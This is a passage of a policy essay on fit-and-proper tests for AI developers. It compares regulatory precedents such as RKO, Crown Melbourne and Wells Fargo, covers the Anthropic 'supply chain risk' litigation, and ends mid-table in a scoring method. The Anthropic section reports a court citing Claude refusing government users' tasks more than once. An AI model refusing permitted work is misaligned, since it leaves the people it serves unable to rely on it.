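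The FCC let RKO sell its stations instead of ruling on its appeal. In *Statement on Settlement Agreement of RKO Broadcast Properties*, Quello (1988), an FCC commissioner, defended the deal as a difficult balance and quoted Franklin Roosevelt's view that such tribunals should look "forward to results rather than backward to precedent". Disney paid $324 million for the Los Angeles station. About two-thirds, or $216 million, went to RKO, and the rest went to the company that had first challenged it 23 years earlier. TIME had reported in 1987 that RKO had agreed to sell the station to Disney for $217 million, so the finding of dishonesty seems to have cost RKO almost nothing on that sale. RKO sold its last station in 1991.

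Viewers lost very little because the new owners used the same channels, which made it much easier to remove RKO. Several rivals were also eager to take its place. An AI regulator that refused Birch a licence could not give Birch's models to Alder unless Birch agreed to sell them.

### BSkyB and the newspapers down the corridor

In 2011 the public learned that journalists at the News of the World, a British tabloid, had hacked into many people's voicemail. The newspaper belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which also held about 40 percent of the parent company of British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB), the country's largest pay-television company. Ofcom, which licenses British broadcasters, had to decide whether BSkyB was still fit and proper to hold a licence.

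Ofcom's *Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, from September 2012, accepted that the phone hacking could count although it had nothing to do with broadcasting. Otherwise, a broadcaster could keep its licence however badly its owners behaved in other businesses. Ofcom then considered how much influence the people involved had over BSkyB.

Most of the decision concerns Rupert's son James, who had chaired both the newspaper company and BSkyB's parent. In 2008 he approved a settlement with a hacking victim for at least £425,000 in damages. That was 70 percent more than the highest figure the company's barrister had thought likely, and James did not ask to see the barrister's opinion. Ofcom concluded that his conduct "repeatedly fell short" of what it expected from a chief executive and chairman, but found no reasonable basis for saying he had deliberately done wrong.

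BSkyB kept its licences. Ofcom had no evidence that BSkyB had taken part in the newspapers' wrongdoing, and the company had a good record of following broadcasting rules. James Murdoch was no longer chairman of BSkyB's parent, only one of its fourteen directors. Ofcom left it to the board and shareholders to decide whether he should stay, and warned that it would look again if new evidence appeared.

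A small broadcaster with the same facts might well have passed too, because the decision does not rest on what viewers would have lost. The case is therefore not a clear example of a company being too big to punish.

Applied to AI developers, Ofcom's approach would give a parent company's record more weight the more control the parent has over the laboratory. The FCC had found that RKO and General Tire operated as one integrated company, with the same chairman. Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns outright, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, are closer to RKO than to BSkyB. An investor with a minority stake in an otherwise independent laboratory would be more like News Corporation, and its old violations should usually count for less.

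### Pfizer's spare subsidiary, and the banks' waivers

American law requires the government to exclude companies from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, if they are convicted of certain health-care crimes. Exclusion would ruin a large drug company, and patients would lose coverage for its medicines.

In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mainly over its marketing of the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that regulators had not approved, and a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty. CNN reported in 2010 that Pfizer's group had set up this subsidiary in 2007, on the day its lawyers agreed a deal with prosecutors in an earlier kickback case, and that it had never sold a pill. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in that case too and was excluded from the public programmes, while Pfizer went on selling to them. Michael Loucks,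 a prosecutor, told CNN that officials had to consider whether excluding the whole company would harm patients.

His worry was reasonable, but excluding a company with no products protected nobody. The American coal-mining rule, which counts every mine an applicant owns or controls, would have closed this route and forced officials to choose openly between excluding Pfizer and letting it stay.

The rest of the settlement was more substantial. Pfizer paid a criminal fine of over $1 billion and signed a five-year agreement under which its executives and a board committee had to certify that the company was complying with the law. But Pfizer had signed a similar agreement in 2004, after an earlier marketing case, so there was reason to doubt that another would be enough.

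The SEC has faced a milder version of this choice with banks. A large company convicted of a crime automatically loses certain privileges, including the right to sell new securities without waiting for the SEC's staff to review the paperwork. The SEC can waive the loss, and in 2014 it did for the Royal Bank of Scotland after a Japanese subsidiary pleaded guilty to manipulating a benchmark interest rate. Commissioner Kara Stein dissented, saying she feared a new policy that some firms were "too big to bar".

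A year later five large banks pleaded guilty in cases about rigged currency markets and interest rates, and they received waivers too. Stein dissented again, arguing that the SEC should respond to repeated crimes by revoking old waivers, not granting new ones. Her colleague Daniel Gallagher argued that Congress and the SEC had never meant disqualification as an extra punishment, and that officials should therefore ask only whether the offence made the bank's disclosures to investors less reliable.

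Gallagher's test is sensible in principle. But the banks' customers did not depend on this privilege, and losing it would mostly have made the banks' fundraising slower and more expensive. If officials will spare repeat offenders even that, they would probably soon make exceptions to an automatic ban on a leading AI developer.

### Crown Melbourne, unfit but open

Melbourne's only casino kept operating after a public inquiry found its owner, Crown Melbourne, unsuitable to hold the licence. *The Report* (2021) of the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence found that, from 2011, Crown had reduced its casino tax with deductions that its own lawyers thought were wrong or probably wrong, and had hidden their true nature from the regulator. By the time of the report, Crown had repaid more than A$61.5 million in tax and interest. It had also claimed to have the world's best approach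 to problem gambling while neglecting its duties to people whose lives gambling was ruining.

The company had also bullied the regulator and given it false or misleading information. Ray Finkelstein, the former judge who led the inquiry, wrote that unsuitability was the only finding open to him.

He found it much harder to decide what should follow. Cancelling the licence would have upheld the integrity of the licensing system, but it could also have badly hurt the state's economy and many people who had done nothing wrong. "In reality there is no correct view," he wrote. The deciding factor was that Crown had already appointed a new board and senior executives and begun an expensive reform programme, which he thought likely to succeed.

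Victoria followed his main recommendation and appointed a special manager for two years. He had proposed that Crown pay for the manager, who would attend board meetings, read confidential and legally privileged documents, and order the board to act or to stop acting. At the end of the period, Crown would lose its licence automatically unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that it had become suitable.

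The new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), also started planning an orderly handover to another operator in case Crown did not reform in time, according to its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024). This made the threat of cancellation more believable, since a regulator with nobody else to run the casino might be unwilling to close it. The VGCCC also fined Crown A$120 million and then A$30 million over its treatment of gamblers. The maximum single penalty was A$1 million before the inquiry, according to VGCCC's *Crown Casino*, and is now A$100 million.

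In March 2024 the VGCCC declared Crown suitable. The investment company Blackstone had bought its parent, most of the board was now independent, and James Packer, the former chairman whose influence the inquiry had criticised, had no remaining interest. Customers now needed a card and a preset limit to play the gambling machines. The special manager had found no sign of the old serious and systemic failures.

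The company kept its licence between failing in 2021 and passing in 2024, but almost all of its leaders were replaced. This makes the result more believable, because Finkelstein had blamed the old board, its executives and Packer's influence for much of the misconduct. Still, nearly any company would behave well for two years with a supervisor in the boardroom and its licence at stake. The VGCCC seems to have shared this concern, since it decided to keep monitoring the reforms after the special manager left.

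### Wells Fargo stops growing

Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for, because managers had set sales targets that were very hard to meet honestly. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. Further abuses came to light, including charging borrowers for car insurance they did not need.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until the bank improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors. The Federal Reserve said Wells Fargo had pursued growth without making sure that it was managing the risks, so limiting its growth directly addressed the cause of the problem.

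The order provided for an outside review of the bank's first improvements by September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025. By then the bank had changed its chief executive twice and, by its own account, added about 10,000 people to its risk and control staff.

Other regulators had also issued orders against the bank, so nobody can say how much of this the cap achieved. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion, including refunds, for mistreating customers across more than 16 million accounts, and some of that mistreatment had continued after 2018. But unlike a fine, which ends once a company pays it, the cap made the bank lose business every year that it failed to satisfy its supervisors. It was also the only restriction that shareholders constantly asked about.

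### How far does the pattern hold?

These cases cannot show how often authorities remove important companies, because people remember them for being unusual, but they do show some of the authorities' reasons. Finkelstein and Loucks both openly worried about harming innocent people, and the Federal Reserve chose a sanction that let customers keep their bank. BSkyB does not really belong with these cases, since Ofcom never found it unfit. The SEC's waivers suggest that large companies can also escape penalties that would hardly affect the public.

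In September 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence because it judged that the company was not fit and proper to hold one. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes and Uber's use of software that could hide its cars from officials. About 3.5 million people used the app in London. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in 2018, after it had changed its management and practices, a court gave it a 15-month licence with conditions. The authority refused Uber a licence again in 2019, and a court again let it continue operating.

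There are exceptions. In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had more than a million depositors, after auditors found enormous fraud. But the bank was also insolvent, so keeping it open might only have increased the losses. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed largely because its clients left, which they could do because other firms did the same work.

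The most important factor, then, is probably whether customers can go elsewhere. Frontier AI developers may be easier to refuse than a casino or a bank, because several companies sell broadly similar models and a business can usually switch, with some trouble. Refusing permission for Birch's next model would also leave its current one available. Finkelstein had no similar option, because closing the casino would have ended its existing service.

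This may change as hospitals and government departments build more of their work around one company's models. A regulator that wants to be able to reject a company in 2030 would need to plan for a replacement well in advance, as the VGCCC did.

### Would a cap on computing power work like the cap on Wells Fargo?

Suppose a regulator finds that Birch's safety reports have been unreliable and caps the computing power Birch may use at today's level until outside reviewers are satisfied. Birch could go on serving its customers, as Wells Fargo did, and its investors would press the managers to fix the problem. The cost to Birch would grow for as long as it delayed, so the regulator would not have to calculate a fine large enough to change Birch's behavior.

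In one way a cap suits AI better than banking. Sales targets, more than the size of the balance sheet, led Wells Fargo's staff to cheat customers. But more computing power generally allows an AI developer to build more capable models, which can be more dangerous. A cap on computing power would therefore slow the growth of the danger while the company fixed its problems.

But a cap on computing power would only slow the company down. A cap on assets keeps a bank the same size, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of chips, as OpenAI did with o1-mini. A company with a fixed amount of computing power could still train a more dangerous model every year, so the regulator would have to lower the cap from time to time or test the models as well. The cap would also do nothing about a dangerous model that Birch had already trained.

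Birch could also choose what to cut to stay under its cap, as Wells Fargo did when it made room partly by turning away large corporate deposits. Birch might reduce its service to customers and use the chips for training, which is the opposite of what the regulator would want. A cap on training and research alone would prevent that, but someone would then have to decide which work counts as research, as under California's SB 27, and Birch would have a strong incentive to label its research as something else. The Federal Reserve faced a mild form of this problem in 2020, when it excluded some emergency loans to small businesses from Wells Fargo's cap. Those loans were easy to identify because they belonged to government programmes.

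The cap would also be hard to enforce. Banks report their assets under standard accounting rules, auditors check the figures, and Federal Reserve examiners know the bank well. AI developers have no such standard for reporting computing power, and they may rent chips from several cloud companies in several countries. If the regulator imposed the cap because it could not believe Birch's reports, it could hardly rely on Birch to report its own computing power. It could ask the cloud companies for their records and check how much electricity the data centres use, which is perhaps easier than verifying a safety report, but it would need the legal power to do so.

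The biggest difference is speed. While Wells Fargo's assets stayed flat for seven years, those of JPMorgan Chase, its largest competitor, grew by about 70 percent. If the computing power of Birch's rivals doubled every year, Birch would fall further behind in one year than Wells Fargo did in seven. After seven years, a rival that had started with the same computing power as Birch would have 128 times as much.

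Wells Fargo remained a very large and profitable bank while it was capped, but a frontier developer capped for even two years might fall behind the frontier. A long computing cap would therefore be much closer to exclusion than the Wells Fargo cap was, and a regulator should want almost as much evidence for it as for exclusion. Even for a cap of a few months, the regulator would need to know in advance what Birch had to fix and how reviewers would check it. The Federal Reserve had decades of experience in judging how banks manage risk, and its cap still lasted almost seven years longer than its original timetable suggested.

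## Could governments or rivals misuse such a test?

Yes, and a test based only on whether a company is "trustworthy" would be the easiest to misuse. Officials could refuse a company because they disliked its politics and cite distrust as the reason. In 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic partly on the ground that it could not trust the company, and two courts disagreed about whether that was lawful. Rivals could also file complaints to damage a competitor's record. Counting only specified violations that a court has found would reduce both risks but not eliminate them.

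### How a vague standard hides a motive

Suppose Birch's chief executive criticises the president on television, and a month later officials refuse Birch a licence because they do not trust it. Their distrust may be sincere, since Birch did keep those customer conversations, or it may be a pretext. Birch would have to prove their motive, which is hard when the same refusal would be lawful if they honestly doubted its safety reports.

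If the law lets officials refuse a company only when a court has found that it deceived an authority, they have to name the finding, and anyone can verify it. But officials can still choose whose record to examine. Nearly every large company has some violation on its record, so if many kinds of offence counted, an official could find one for almost any company he disliked. The government also brings many of the cases that create a record. An administration could sue a developer, win on a minor count, and then cite the judgment when the developer wants to release its next model.

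### The "supply chain risk" label

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that order, issued in August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company.

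On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws that let the department exclude suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate its systems.

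Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk analysis, gave several reasons. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law and wanted an approval role in operations, and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He also objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and feared that it might disable or alter a model during combat.

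Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the model is running on the department's systems, and the government stopped relying on the fear that it could. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was "trust", and Lin found that the distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against speech, had given no proper notice, and had broken the first of the two laws.

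The government won under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided two to one in September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute during an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

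The statute before Lin concerns what an "adversary" might do, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". Each court could therefore be right about its own statute, although they plainly disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority also thought the supplier's motive was irrelevant under its statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the opinion as focusing on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors", and that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk merely by enforcing a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

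The department had a real problem, because an army needs to know that its software will follow instructions, whatever the supplier's motives. Lin agreed that the department could buy from someone else. But labelling a company a danger and ordering other companies to shun it is much harsher than refusing to buy from it. Critics who thought the government had gone too far were a varied group. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief for Anthropic jointly with the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

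Anthropic's past conduct would have helped it under an ordinary fit-and-proper test. The department had given it an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret facility clearance. Lin found no documented supply-chain concern before March 2026. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer instead spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a prediction about future disagreements, which a company can do little to rebut except by agreeing with the government.

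On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The June export controls and GPT-5.6

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the 12 June controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by letter. They required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's memo *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

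The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. It considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced AI. This is a serious reason, and officials may have had evidence they could not reveal.

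Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind about chip sales to China, but had never sent one so broad. Some people speculated that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Defense Department. The article doesn't endorse that theory, but points out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would fix it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

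Two weeks later Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for releases. The following week he withdrew the controls altogether. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

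Also in late June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a few partners after a government request rather than an order. This weakens the theory that officials were targeting only Anthropic. But a request is even harder to challenge than a secret letter, because a company that complies voluntarily has no decision to appeal.

None of the reasons the government has given for these actions concerns a tax, consumer-protection or antitrust violation, so the actions are evidence about broad discretion but provide little evidence about the effects of counting violations. Someone who favours a record test could argue that officials already judge which developers to trust under hardly any rules, so a short statutory list would restrain them. An opponent could answer that officials who apply a law against sabotage too broadly would do the same with a fitness test. The risk of misuse depends largely on whether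 the new test would replace the informal powers or add to them.

### What the FCC has done with its powers

The FCC has had a character test for decades, along with a broader duty to serve the "public interest", and activists on both sides of American politics have tried to use them. In July 2023 the Media and Democracy Project, an advocacy group, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of Fox's Philadelphia television station. It argued that Fox lacked the necessary character because Fox News had broadcast false claims about the 2020 election. A Delaware judge had found that the claims about Dominion, a voting-machine company, were false, and Fox had paid $787.5 million to settle Dominion's lawsuit. But Fox settled before a jury could decide whether it knew the claims were false, and the FCC does not license cable channels such as Fox News.

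In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced that the agency had rejected the Fox petition and three complaints by a conservative group about ABC, CBS and NBC stations. She said all four sought to use the licensing power as a weapon against speech. Six days later, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC revived the three complaints but not the Fox petition. It said it had decided the three too early, without enough investigation. Unlike those complaints, the Fox petition rested at least in part on a court finding.

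That July the FCC approved the sale of CBS's parent company, Paramount, a few weeks after Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. Carr denied any connection. In September he criticised a monologue by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week.

The FCC did not revoke a licence in any of these cases. But a broadcaster that needs the regulator's goodwill may give in long before that, and an AI developer would feel even more pressure, because it could lose its lead if it were delayed by a few months. The FCC's experience also shows that a government should consider how its opponents would use such a test before writing one.

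### Complaints from rivals

In broadcasting, a rival once had a direct reason to attack a competitor's record. RKO's challenger in Los Angeles received $108 million. The FCC later ruled that challengers who withdrew could recover only their legitimate expenses, and in 1996 Congress stopped it from considering a rival's application until it had decided against renewing the existing licence. An AI regulator could copy both rules. But Alder would gain from Birch's exclusion even without a payment, because some of Birch's customers would switch to Alder.

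A company can benefit when the government excludes its rival. In February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. There is no sign that OpenAI had asked for the exclusion, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But a less scrupulous rival could bring an antitrust suit mainly to put a competitor's licence at risk.

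A record test would also make companies willing to pay more to settle ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a customer sues Birch for $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of winning. Ignoring legal fees, Birch should pay no more than about $2 million to settle. If losing would also keep a model worth $1 billion off the market, Birch's expected loss is 20 percent of $1.01 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $202 million. The customer's lawyer could then demand about a hundred times as much for the same case.

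That calculation assumes settlements do not count. If they did, Birch would have a reason to fight every case to the end, including the ones it deserved to lose, and customers with good claims would wait years for their money. A regulator could reduce both problems by looking at the conduct behind a case and giving little weight to its outcome, but this would take much more time and skill.

### A smaller field, and the case for counting antitrust anyway

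Exclusion could also leave too few developers. A rule that barred every company with a final or settled competition or consumer penalty above €1 billion would remove Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition, and refusing either of them would become harder because their customers would have fewer alternatives. Anthropic might also suffer, because Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power. The rule would therefore have to distinguish between developing models and renting out chips.

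Yet ignoring antitrust violations is also risky. A company that illegally shut out rivals can use the money, data or customers it gained to build AI, and may come to lead the AI market because it broke the law in another. This worry arose in the American search case against Google, where the judge barred exclusive deals for distributing Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine.

Nobody can say how much of Gemini's success comes from the unlawful contracts, since Google was also a leading AI research company for years before that ruling. An AI regulator could not work this out any better than the antitrust court. It would do better to check whether Google is obeying the court's order, and refuse permission if it is not. Excluding Google for the old violation would remove a competitor, which would protect competition only if Google's unlawful advantage would otherwise keep other companies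 out permanently.

### Developers in other countries

A government can require a licence from any company that offers a model to its residents, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from training one in China. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. A licence requirement would work fairly well for paid services but badly for open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, which people can download and run on their own computers. Once a model's files are public, refusing a licence mostly affects law-abiding businesses.

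The United States could exert some influence over training by making a developer's record a condition for buying advanced chips. Its programme for approved data centres already requires past compliance with export rules. But the buyer may be a cloud company that rents the chips to several developers, and smuggling or Chinese-made chips would weaken the condition over time. A strict test at home with weak control abroad would put domestic developers at a disadvantage without making the world's models much safer. This supports a narrow test more than it supports having no test, because most careful developers would lose little under a rule against lying to regulators.

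Counting foreign records would also invite political misuse. China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Google in February 2025, on the day new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, and reportedly dropped it in September, during trade talks. A test that counted foreign investigations would let another government damage an American developer's standing at home. Counting only final findings would help, but officials would still have to decide which countries' courts were independent enough to trust.

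### Safeguards

The most useful protection is probably to publish which violations count, how old they may be, and what a company can say in its defence. Requiring written reasons restrains officials only if someone reviews them. Both laws used against Anthropic required a written determination that exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which milder measures the department had considered.

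Requiring a final court finding would exclude rumours, open investigations and disputes in the press. It would also exclude most settlements, and it could make a regulator wait years, as with Google's Android fine. Making an exception for settlements in which the company admits the facts would add some of the best evidence without relying on accusations.

Advance notice matters because officials can be wrong about technology. One exchange of letters might have dispelled Michael's fear that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, which the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company without first giving it a proper chance to respond. The court left Hesai on the list but sent the decision back to the department. A month later, the same court accepted notice after the event in Anthropic's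 case, which the statute allows when national security is urgent. A regulator facing a dangerous model would sometimes need the same exception, but it should then have to hear the company within days.

Court review is slow, and it depends on the standard judges apply. Lin issued a preliminary order within a month of the designation, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion in April. That court's full decision took until September. The export controls ended within three weeks, too soon for a full trial, and export-control law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary review of agency action. Judges can check whether a company lied to a regulator far more easily than whether an official was right to distrust the company.

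An independent decision-maker would have less motive to misuse the test. The body that decides on licences should not also buy AI for the army, negotiate trade deals or bring the lawsuits that create a company's record. Independence is hard to guarantee in the United States now. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. A new AI commission might be no better protected, which is another reason to give it a short list of violations to consider and very little freedom to add others.

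## How could a record be weighed without an outright ban?

A regulator could use each past violation to decide how closely to check a developer's statements, and base the decision about a particular model on the safety tests. American prosecutors already weigh companies' records case by case. Two consumer agencies tried to go further, but one withdrew its rule and the other has spent three years in court.

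### How prosecutors weigh old misconduct

In September 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors how much an old case should count when they decide whether and how to charge a company. Under the current wording, which dates from May 2024 and appears in the department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal cases resolved more than ten years before the conduct under investigation, and to civil and regulatory cases resolved more than five years before it. Recent American criminal cases count most, as does misconduct by the same staff or under the same managers. Past misconduct also counts for more if it is similar to the conduct under investigation.

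The age of an earlier case is measured from its resolution to the new conduct, which matters when cases are slow. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 and again in 2019, but FTC (2023) alleges that Facebook broke the first order within months. If so, the first order gets no discount for age, even though the settlements were seven years apart.

A licensing authority usually has no new offence to count from, so it would have to count back from the date of the application. It should probably count back to the date the misconduct ended. If it counted back to the final ruling instead, Google's Android case would be treated as new in 2026, and Google would in effect be worse off for having appealed.

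Two other parts of the guidance would suit AI developers. Under the 2022 version, quoted in Jenner & Block's *Deputy Attorney General Announces Revisions to DOJ's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*, prosecutors should compare a company in a highly regulated industry with "similarly situated companies". That would help stop a regulator from marking a company down merely for being large. Prosecutors should also give minimal weight to an acquired company's misconduct before the purchase if the buyer has brought it into a well-designed compliance programme and fixed the cause.

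In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own offence, cooperates fully and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a previous criminal case is aggravating if it falls "within the last five years" or involved similar misconduct, however long ago.

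The consequences are mild, though. A company with such a record that has done everything else right will usually still avoid prosecution. It gets an agreement lasting less than three years, a fine at least 50% below the bottom of the range, and no independent monitor. An AI regulator should not waive the monitor, because companies that repeat an offence need one most. The clause also covers only criminal cases, so neither of Meta's two big consumer settlements would count.

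### A register of companies under orders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders and other financial companies, adopted a rule in July 2024 creating a register of repeat offenders. Its director, Rohit Chopra, said financial firms too often "treat penalties for illegal activity as the cost of doing business", according to The Hill's *Consumer protection agency goes after repeat offenders*.

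The rule covered most nonbank financial companies. A company under a final public order for breaking consumer law had to send the bureau a copy and list the laws involved. Orders agreed to in settlements also counted, which would have closed the gap that let so many cases escape the contractor rule of 2000. Larger companies under the bureau's supervision also had to name an executive to state each year whether the company had found any breach of the order. But a CFPB official told The Hill that the bureau had not set up a procedure for appealing a listing or getting off the register.

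Under new leadership, the CFPB said in April 2025 that it would not prioritise action against companies that missed the remaining deadlines, and it withdrew the rule that October. Its *Registry of Nonbank Covered Persons Subject to Certain Agency and Court Orders* (2025) called the benefits "speculative and unquantified" and said they did not justify the costs. The bureau had earlier estimated that registering an order would cost a company $350 and an annual report $2,100. As many as 7,752 companies would have had to register, and the bureau would have needed five full-time staff and $2.5 million a year for contractors.

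The bureau was right that nobody had measured the benefits. But the rule had been in force for only 13 months, so there was little chance to find out whether it reduced repeat offending.

The objection about cost hardly applies to frontier AI. If a dozen developers had ten orders each, registering all the orders and filing a year's reports would cost about $294,000 in total, based on the bureau's figures. Even if the cost were ten times that, companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford it. An AI register should still have a way to correct mistakes and should show whether each case is final, under appeal or settled.

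### The FTC's attempt to hold back Meta's launches

The FTC's 2023 proposal was much stronger. Meta was already under a 2020 order that required a privacy review of every new or changed product and expanded the role of an independent assessor. The FTC said the assessor had found several gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and alleged that Meta had let some app developers keep access to users' data after promising to cut them off. It proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses.

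Like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, this would have cost the company more the longer it took to fix the problem. The assessor's findings would also have had an immediate consequence, which they apparently lacked under the 2020 order. An AI regulator could likewise hold back a developer's next model until an outsider confirmed that the developer's incident reports were complete.

The condition would need more careful wording. A ban on any modified feature would also stop a developer from repairing a dangerous fault, so safety fixes need an exception. "No material gaps" is also a vague standard, because a strict assessor might never confirm that a company of Meta's size meets it, while one who wanted to keep the work might confirm it at once. A list of the failures the developer has to correct would be better.

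The FTC's proposal has not taken effect. The FTC (2024) decided in January 2024 that it had authority to reopen the order, while Meta was asking the courts to stop it. A trial judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him in May 2025, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists a new round of briefs that ended in May 2026 and a separate constitutional challenge that has been on hold since June 2025. Meta's lawyer argued that the court alone has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

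The argument has therefore been mostly about who may change the order, and hardly about whether holding back launches is a good idea. An AI regulator could avoid some of this dispute by writing the possible conditions into the permission from the start, so that a developer knows what will follow if an assessor finds a serious problem.

### A method with six factors

The Justice Department's guidance lists ten considerations and leaves prosecutors to balance them. For AI developers, six would probably be enough: how firmly established the violation is, whether it was intentional, how similar the breached duty is to the developer's duties under AI law, how recent the violation is, how senior the people involved were, and what the company has repaired since.

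Consider an invented developer, Cedar, with three matters on its record.

- **A privacy settlement.** Last year Cedar paid to settle a state's claim that it had trained models on customers' private files after promising not to. It admitted nothing, but emails in the case show that a product director knew the promise was false. Cedar says it has stopped, and no outsider has checked.
- **A monopoly ruling.** A court found last year that Cedar's exclusive contracts with phone makers unlawfully shut out rivals. The chief executive had signed them when the law was unsettled. Cedar is appealing, and meanwhile obeys the court's order.
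- **A tax dispute.** The tax authority says that Cedar undervalued software it transferred to an Irish subsidiary seven years ago. The finance chief approved the valuation, and Cedar disclosed its method on the tax return. No court has ruled, and Cedar has since adopted a more cautious method, which the authority has not yet accepted.

The table scores each matter from 0 to 3 on each factor, and higher scores mean more reason for concern. Intent and similarity count double because the regulator mainly wants to know whether it can believe Cedar's safety reports. The intent score is based mostly on the ranking of violations by how much they reveal about honesty.

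| Factor | What earns 0 | What earns 3 | Privacy settlement | Monopoly ruling | Tax dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How firmly established | An accusation | A final finding or an admission | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Intent (double) | A good-faith dispute | A planned deception | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity to AI duties (double) | No connection | A false report to an authority | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recency | Over ten years old | Under two years old | 3 | 3 | 1 |
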